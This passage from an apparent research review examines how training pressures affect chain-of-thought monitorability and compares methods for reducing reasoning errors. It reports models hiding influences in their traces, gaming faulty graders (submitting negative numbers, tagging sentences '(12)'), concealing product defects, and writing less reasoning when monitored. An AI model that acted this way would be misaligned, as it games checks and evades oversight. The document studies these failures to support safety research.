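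| Training problems | Gain by step 300 | Further change by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All types | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| All except following instructions | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the improvement in monitorability came early in training, and some of it later disappeared when models were trained only on mathematics. Greater capability does not fully explain the improvement, because for some combinations of model and subject, monitorability tended to be lower when accuracy was higher. Xiong and colleagues link the gains mainly to narrower, more predictable responses and more attention to the prompt, and they found no sign that the models relied more on their reasoning traces. Monitorability was also lower on hard test questions than on easy ones. A drop late in training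 might therefore have nothing to do with a step penalty, and only a comparison with training on outcome reward alone could show whether the penalty contributed.

Length pressure is a closer comparison because, like a penalty on false claims, it gives a model a reason to write less, though it doesn't depend on which steps are true. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters with three kinds of length pressure. One cut off every trace at a fixed limit, one put a target length in the prompt, and one used Kimi k1.5's reward for being shorter than other attempts at the same problem.

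To test monitorability, the researchers gave the models information that might sway them and checked whether a monitor could tell from the trace when it did. In one test, the models learned a user's opinions before helping with a decision. Even with traces up to 70% shorter, no model's score fell by more than 0.08. A model can admit this kind of influence in one sentence, and the shortest traces often opened with such an admission.

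The other test used medical questions with a misleading remark, for example that most colleagues favoured a particular wrong answer. Most of the trained models lost 0.1 or less. But with the shortest target length, all three lost more than 0.2, and the smallest model fell from 0.87 to 0.62. The loss depended more on how far training had shortened a model's usual traces than on their final length.

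The traces hid the remark's influence in two ways. When the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave the suggested answer, the monitor judged that the model had ignored the remark in 40% of cases, up from 6% before training. The 4-billion-parameter model mentioned the remark as if it merely confirmed a medical argument in 37% of cases, up from 11%, with lines such as "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma (C) as the adverse effect".

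A step penalty could encourage the same behaviour more directly. "Most of my colleagues say C, so the answer is C" shows a monitor what influenced the answer, but it is also a bad argument for a wrong answer. A scorer that checks whether each step follows would mark it down, but might not mark down a plausible medical argument for the same answer, especially if the scorer is weak at medicine. The penalty would then favour the trace that hides the influence.

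Lewis-Lim and colleagues also measured faithfulness, by testing whether a trace helped other models predict how the trained model would answer similar questions. Faithfulness fell in 11 of 15 settings, mostly because models answered less consistently, which no trace could have offset. But in one case, Kimi k1.5's length reward shortened the traces by 65% and faithfulness rose slightly, so pressure on a trace doesn't always make it less faithful. Bakker and Anwar (2026) report in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that training can also improve monitorability deliberately, with a reward for traces that are informative about the model's output.

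None of these experiments penalized false steps and then measured monitorability. A direct test would train one copy of a model with outcome reward alone, another with an added penalty on false steps, and a third with an equally large penalty on randomly chosen steps. Comparing the two penalized copies would separate the effect of penalizing false steps from the effect of penalizing steps in general. Researchers would then measure how often a monitor detects planted influences in each copy's traces, and how well each copy solves the problems without writing out its reasoning.

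### Models that need their traces less

In March 2026 OpenAI still described models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor, but by the end of the year it was reporting a decline. According to the system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the model's traces contain less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models. The technology news site The Stack reported that Astra often wrote shorter traces that left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needs, and that more of its traces were empty or nearly so. OpenAI was confident that changes in architecture had not caused the decline. It noted that the decline coincided with a greater ability to do tasks without writing out any reasoning.

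The results are less alarming for ordinary use. OpenAI says its evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests in which it told the model to do so. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning disguised as unrelated text, and Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break security and safety restrictions.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied two abilities that could make a model harder to monitor: reasoning without a trace and controlling what the trace contains. Models that were better at predicting text before any reinforcement learning could do more without a trace, and some changes in architecture also increased this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the trace. The researchers consider both abilities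 imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. Monitorability can therefore decline even if a developer never grades a trace.

In AISI's tests, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026) also found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had expected. The Chinese news site Phoenix reports some of the figures (凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). Without writing any working, Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The best result among models tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

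Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when asked to, but they had difficulty keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this without being asked. Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported lower monitorability in their newest models. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew they were being monitored.

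These results matter for a step penalty because they raise s, the chance that a model recovers from an error it hasn't written down. The counting problem would take a competition student a minute or two, so a model like Astra could make the mistake, notice the overlap and reach 33 without writing any of this down. On a problem that easy, s is close to q, and even a small penalty on "so 41" favors leaving both the error and its correction out of the written reasoning.

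AISI sees no sign that the decline in monitorability will reverse by itself, but it still considers monitoring useful where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. A penalty on false steps would therefore do the least harm to monitoring on long, difficult problems. However, those are also the problems on which labellers make the most mistakes and a model has the most to gain from trying ideas that turn out to be false.

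## Ways to reduce errors without penalizing the working

Most side effects of a step penalty arise because it scores the same text in which the model tries things out. A developer who wants fewer errors can score some other text instead, or keep step scores out of training. OpenAI described the trace as a private space where a model can "think whatever it wants and not be punished" when explaining why traces are useful to monitors. Most of the methods below are designed to preserve that freedom.

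### Grading the finished solution

Proofs are the obvious place to start, because a false step can invalidate a whole proof. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a DeepSeek model to write proofs in ordinary language. The model reasons in its trace, then submits a proof and its own evaluation of that proof. The reward depends only on the two submitted texts. In the counting problem, the model could write "so 41" in its trace without penalty, but would lose reward if it repeated the claim in the proof.

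Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the verifier, to match mathematicians' scores for proofs. A proof gets 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound apart from minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. At first the verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right low score and inventing a flaw to justify it. They trained another model to check whether the reported flaws existed, and made the verifier's reward depend on the result. The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as rated by the checking model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before.

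Let s be the verifier's score for the proof, s′ the score the model gives its own proof, and m the quality of its written self-evaluation. If the format is right, the reward is:

R = 0.76·s + 0.24·m·(1 − |s′ − s|)

The table assumes that the written self-evaluation gets full marks (m = 1).

| Proof | Score the model gives itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1.00 |
| Correct | 0 | 0.76 |
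| Minor errors | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Minor errors | 1 | 0.50 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 1 | 0 |

A model that detects that its proof has failed gains 0.24 by admitting it. Under a step penalty, an admission can instead draw attention to an error and lower the model's reward. The formula doesn't teach finely graded confidence, though. If the model assigns its proof a 70% chance of being correct and a 30% chance of being worthless, it maximizes its expected reward by giving itself a 1. A squared-error score, like the one for stated confidence described earlier, would favour 0.5.

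Before this training, the model tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Afterwards, its self-assigned scores were accurate enough to pick out the better proofs among 32 attempts at olympiad problems. With a large search, it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human scored 90. When it failed to solve a problem, it usually identified the real gaps in its own proof, which matters more for oversight than the contest scores. The experiments don't separate the effect of rewarding honest self-evaluation from that of rewarding good proofs, or show what happened to the traces.

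### How pressure on the output reaches the trace

Training still affects the trace when the reward ignores it, because a rollout's advantage applies to all its text. As with any outcome reward, a false step like "so 41" becomes less likely if it tends to lead to flawed proofs. This pressure is mostly useful, because the error lowers the reward only when it makes the proof worse.

Habits can also spread from the output to the trace, which one Redwood Research author suspects has happened with Claude. A model trained to express no doubts in its output may start to leave them out of its traces too.

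In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues saw traces become misleading even though no reward applied to them. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on hard mathematics problems with a faulty grader that accepted the right answer or any negative number, and they hinted at this loophole in the instructions. The model learned to write a plausible solution in its trace and then submit a negative number. A monitor reading the trace became much worse at detecting when the model cheated. The same thing happened when the model had to translate theorems into Lean and could earn the reward with a trivial statement.

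Writing down a negative number takes no reasoning, so the model had no need to mention it in the trace. The result may therefore show the trace losing its connection to the answer more than the model deliberately hiding something. The result also depends on a grader with a large loophole, and a developer who grades only finished work has to worry about loopholes most of all.

*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* distinguishes rewards that conflict with a readable trace from those aligned with it or independent of it. In a task that involved tracking coin flips, a conflicting length penalty led the model to use abbreviations too ambiguous for a reader to follow. By this reasoning, a reward for sound proofs should do little harm, because looking for errors in the trace helps the model write a sound proof. A reward for proofs that merely look sound would be riskier. The early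 gains in monitorability that Xiong and colleagues measured came from rewarding only answers and format, so spillover can also help.

### A separate report of errors

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that adds no penalty to the trace or the answer. After answering, the model receives a request for a confession, in which it lists the instructions and goals the answer should have met, assesses whether the answer met each one, and notes any doubts or difficult judgements. A grader scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on a test therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and receives more for admitting it.

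*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why this could favour honesty even when the grader is easy to fool. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding task and a 50% chance of tricking the grader. Cheating then earns more reward than trying to solve the task. A false denial might also trick the confession grader half the time. But a model that knows how it cheated can point to the evidence, and the grader only has to check that evidence. If an honest confession convinces the grader more than half the time, it earns more reward than a denial.

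OpenAI tested confessions with a weak grader. The model had to write sentences of specified lengths, and the grader was bad at counting words. The model learned to fool the grader by putting "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words. The same grader also graded the confessions, yet during training the model came to confess to nearly all its failures.

In a wider set of tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, a version of GPT-5 Thinking broke an instruction and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations it failed to report depends on how often it broke instructions. That share would be 8.8% if the model broke them in half of cases, and 44% if it broke them in a tenth.

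Nearly all of these failures happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realize it had made a mistake. This seriously limits how well confessions can reveal false steps. A model that answers 41 can confess that it suspected an overlap and didn't check, but it can't confess to missing an overlap it never noticed. Confessions are therefore better at exposing shortcuts and known doubts than honest errors. They also don't prevent any of these problems, so someone still has to act on the report.

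In *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a critic on the forum LessWrong expects the method to work less well for much more capable systems. If a model reports that everything is fine, or confesses only to something trivial, checking the report is as hard as checking the answer. Barak and colleagues' argument covers true admissions, which are easy to verify, but is much weaker for false reassurance from a model that can predict what the grader will miss.

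Confessions don't replace the trace either. On OpenAI's monitorability tests, a monitor often did worse with a confession than with the trace, although confessions helped in some cases. Many of those tests check whether a hint influenced the answer, and a model might not count such influence as a violation. Barak and colleagues add that a trace can reveal problems nobody thought to ask about. But confessions still worked when the model answered without a trace, an advantage that matters more as models learn to do without one.

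### Choosing among finished attempts

A developer can also use step scores without training on them. The model writes several solutions, a scorer rates their steps, and the user gets the highest-rated solution. In the experiments by Uesato and colleagues, choosing solutions this way instead of taking the most common answer cut the share of right answers that contained a false step in their working by more than two-thirds. In the counting problem, a scorer that rated each solution by its worst step would choose the clean solution over the self-correcting one. The model wouldn't change, so it would have no incentive to hide its mistakes.

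This protection disappears if the developer later trains the model on the chosen solutions. The model then learns to imitate whatever scored well, including any tendency to leave out errors and corrections.

Selection also works much less well when the model rarely succeeds. Suppose a scorer passes 90% of sound attempts and 10% of unsound ones. If 30% of attempts are sound, about 79% of those that pass are sound. If only 1% of attempts are sound, the figure drops to about 8%, and generating more attempts doesn't raise it. The developer needs a stricter scorer for hard problems.

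Repeated checking can make a scorer stricter. Shao and colleagues used it in their large search, although they scored whole proofs instead of steps. They began with 64 proofs of each problem, checked each proof 64 times, and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping if a proof passed all 64 checks. If a single check missed a flaw 90% of the time and the checks were independent, a flawed proof would pass all 64 only about 0.1% of the time. Checks by the same model tend to miss the same flaws, so the true figure is probably higher. The starting pool alone required 4,096 checks per problem, and a developer has to repeat this computation for every new problem, whereas the computation spent on training serves all later uses.

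### Correcting the first error

Locating an error can also help a developer teach the model what to write instead. In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) give a model one of its own failed traces and a reference solution. The model finds the first error and writes one step to replace it. For a trace that ends in "so 41", the replacement might be "8 of these numbers are multiples of both, so I should subtract them". The researchers discard replacements that reveal the final answer. They then train the model to imitate the correct steps before the error, followed by the new step, and afterwards apply ordinary reinforcement learning on final answers.

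The imitation stage doesn't penalize any text. It still tends to make the false step less likely, because the probabilities of all possible next steps add up to 1, so raising one leaves less for the rest. But it also teaches the model a better step to use instead, whereas the model could avoid a penalty by writing nothing.

To test the replacements, the researchers took 334 problems on which a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had failed all 128 attempts. They gave the model 32 more attempts from each of several starting points.

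| Starting point | Successful attempts | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 0.10% | 40 |
| Correct opening of a failed trace | 0.07% | 31 |
| Opening and the original error | 0.07% | 29 |
| Opening and a replacement written without the reference solution | 0.17% | 47 |
| Opening and a replacement written with it | 1.56% | 80 |

The correct opening alone did not help on these problems, although it did in the VPPO experiment. The replacement step produced the improvement, and most of its benefit came from the reference solution.

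After reinforcement learning, the model averaged 34.9 on four difficult benchmarks, compared with 32.0 for a model trained with reinforcement learning alone and 25.1 before any training. Yang and colleagues report an average that also includes the training problems, which widens the lead over reinforcement learning alone from 3.0 points to 5.5. On the 40 olympiad-level problems they emphasize, the scores were 25.6% and 23.5%, a difference of less than one problem.

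They also found that the model solved more test problems when training stopped at the replacement step (202 of 235) than when the model also imitated everything after that step (111 of 235). They suspect that copying whole solutions narrows what the model explores later.

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, do without the reference solution. Their method, SRPO, works like this:

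1. The model attempts a problem until one attempt fails, dividing its reasoning into separate thoughts.
2. It rereads the failed attempt and names the first wrong thought.
3. It restarts just before that thought and writes four new continuations.
4. Training compares the four results with one another and updates only the new text, leaving the shared opening alone.

The model also trains on four ordinary attempts at the same problem. If it restarts after "There are 16 multiples of 6", a continuation in which it writes "so 41" and then corrects the error counts the same as any other success.

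Among methods using a similar amount of computation, SRPO scored best on 7 of 10 benchmarks for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 6 of 10 for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model. The Qwen model scored 45.5% on physics questions, compared with 26.9% after ordinary outcome training, though results varied widely between runs. But on olympiad problems from the same collection as its training data, it scored 25.5%, compared with 26.0% before either kind of training. Restarting at a random thought did about as well overall as ordinary training, which suggests that the choice of restart point matters.

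The models were mediocre at choosing where to restart. In an audit of the OLMo model on coding problems, about half of the restarts came at or before the point where Claude Opus 4.5 judged the first error to be. For those restarts, at least one of the four continuations succeeded in 28.7% of cases, compared with 16.3% when the opening still contained the error. A badly placed restart mostly wastes computation, but penalizing a step by mistake can train the model against a true statement.

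Both methods need failed attempts, so they can't directly remove a false step like "there are 2 days in a day" from a solution that reaches the right answer. This limit also protects self-correction.

### Rewarding informative traces

Anwar and colleagues do score the trace, but for how much it reveals about the model's output, not for whether it is true. Their reward is based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The model writes 16 traces for the same prompt x. For a rollout with trace z and output o, the score is:

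I = log P(o | z, x) − log [(P(o | z₁, x) + … + P(o | z₁₆, x)) / 16]

The first term depends on how likely the model is to give this output after the trace that produced it, and the second on how likely it is, on average, after any of the 16 traces. If these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6 for the answer 33, the score is log(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41. If the model would answer 33 whatever the trace, the score is 0. Like the reward for causal importance described earlier, this score favours traces that affect the answer. In training, the researchers also adjust for the length of the output and cap the reward.

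In one of their examples, a problem about melting snowballs has the answer 1/5, and the faulty grader again accepts any negative number. A model rewarded for passing the grader and satisfying a monitor worked out 1/2 in its trace but submitted −50. With the information reward added, the model worked out and submitted 1/2, so the trace matched the answer, but both were wrong. In the same way, "so 41" followed by the answer 41 could earn a high score.

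The researchers also used the reward to repair three models whose traces had degraded. They gave no reward for doing the task and penalized large changes in each model's outputs.

| Model | What degraded its traces | Result of the repair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | A length penalty | A monitorability score based on legibility and completeness had fallen from 0.92 to 0.80. It recovered to 0.90, with the median trace still 32% shorter than originally |
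| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to code | A reward for satisfying a monitor, which taught the model to cheat and hide it | Monitor accuracy returned to about 79%, its level before reinforcement learning, and cheating fell below its original rate |
| GPT-OSS-120B as a customer-support agent | Documents telling it to conceal product defects and describing a monitor that would catch it | Monitor accuracy had fallen from 97.8% to 72.8%. It rose to 100%, and the model stopped denying defects |

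The 100% in the last row is less informative than it looks, because the model had stopped deceiving customers by then and a monitor that called every trace honest would also have been right every time. The fall in explicit denials, from 75.7% of cases to none, is more striking because it happened without any reward for honesty.

The results can depend on how strongly training keeps the outputs from changing. In another experiment, Qwen3-32B originally wrote in 11.8% of its traces that it was being tested. After training with the information reward, it did so in 7.2% under the weakest constraint and 28.1% under the strongest. The reward also made GPT-OSS-120B's traces longer. Because the score uses the model's own probabilities, a trace in a private code could score as well as one in plain English. Anwar and colleagues found anecdotal signs of this and suggest using another model's probabilities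 instead.

### Matching the method to the task

A false step does harm in itself mainly when someone or something relies on it before the model corrects it. Nobody relies on the rough work behind a proof, but an agent or a reader may act on a false step at once. Preventing some of these harms needs a check outside training. For example, a program or second model can verify that a folder is a duplicate before the agent deletes it.

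| Case | Is a false step harmful in itself? | What fits best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A checkable proof | Not in the trace, but it is in the submitted proof | Grade the finished proof and reward honest self-evaluation. If the model nearly always fails, teach it a corrected step | The verifier can miss subtle flaws |
| A factual research question | Sometimes, because a false belief can misdirect later searches | Check the finished report against its sources, score stated confidence, and ask for a separate report of doubts | The model can't report an error it hasn't noticed |
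| An agent writing code | Yes, once the agent acts on it | Test the code, check claims before irreversible actions, ask for a confession afterwards, and leave the trace free for monitoring | Faulty tests reward cheating, and confessions come after the damage |
| A trace that users read | Yes, because readers may believe it or act on it | Have the model write a separate explanation for users and grade that. If users must see the trace itself, use step scores to choose among finished attempts | The explanation may not show how the model reached its answer, and choosing among attempts costs more for every question |
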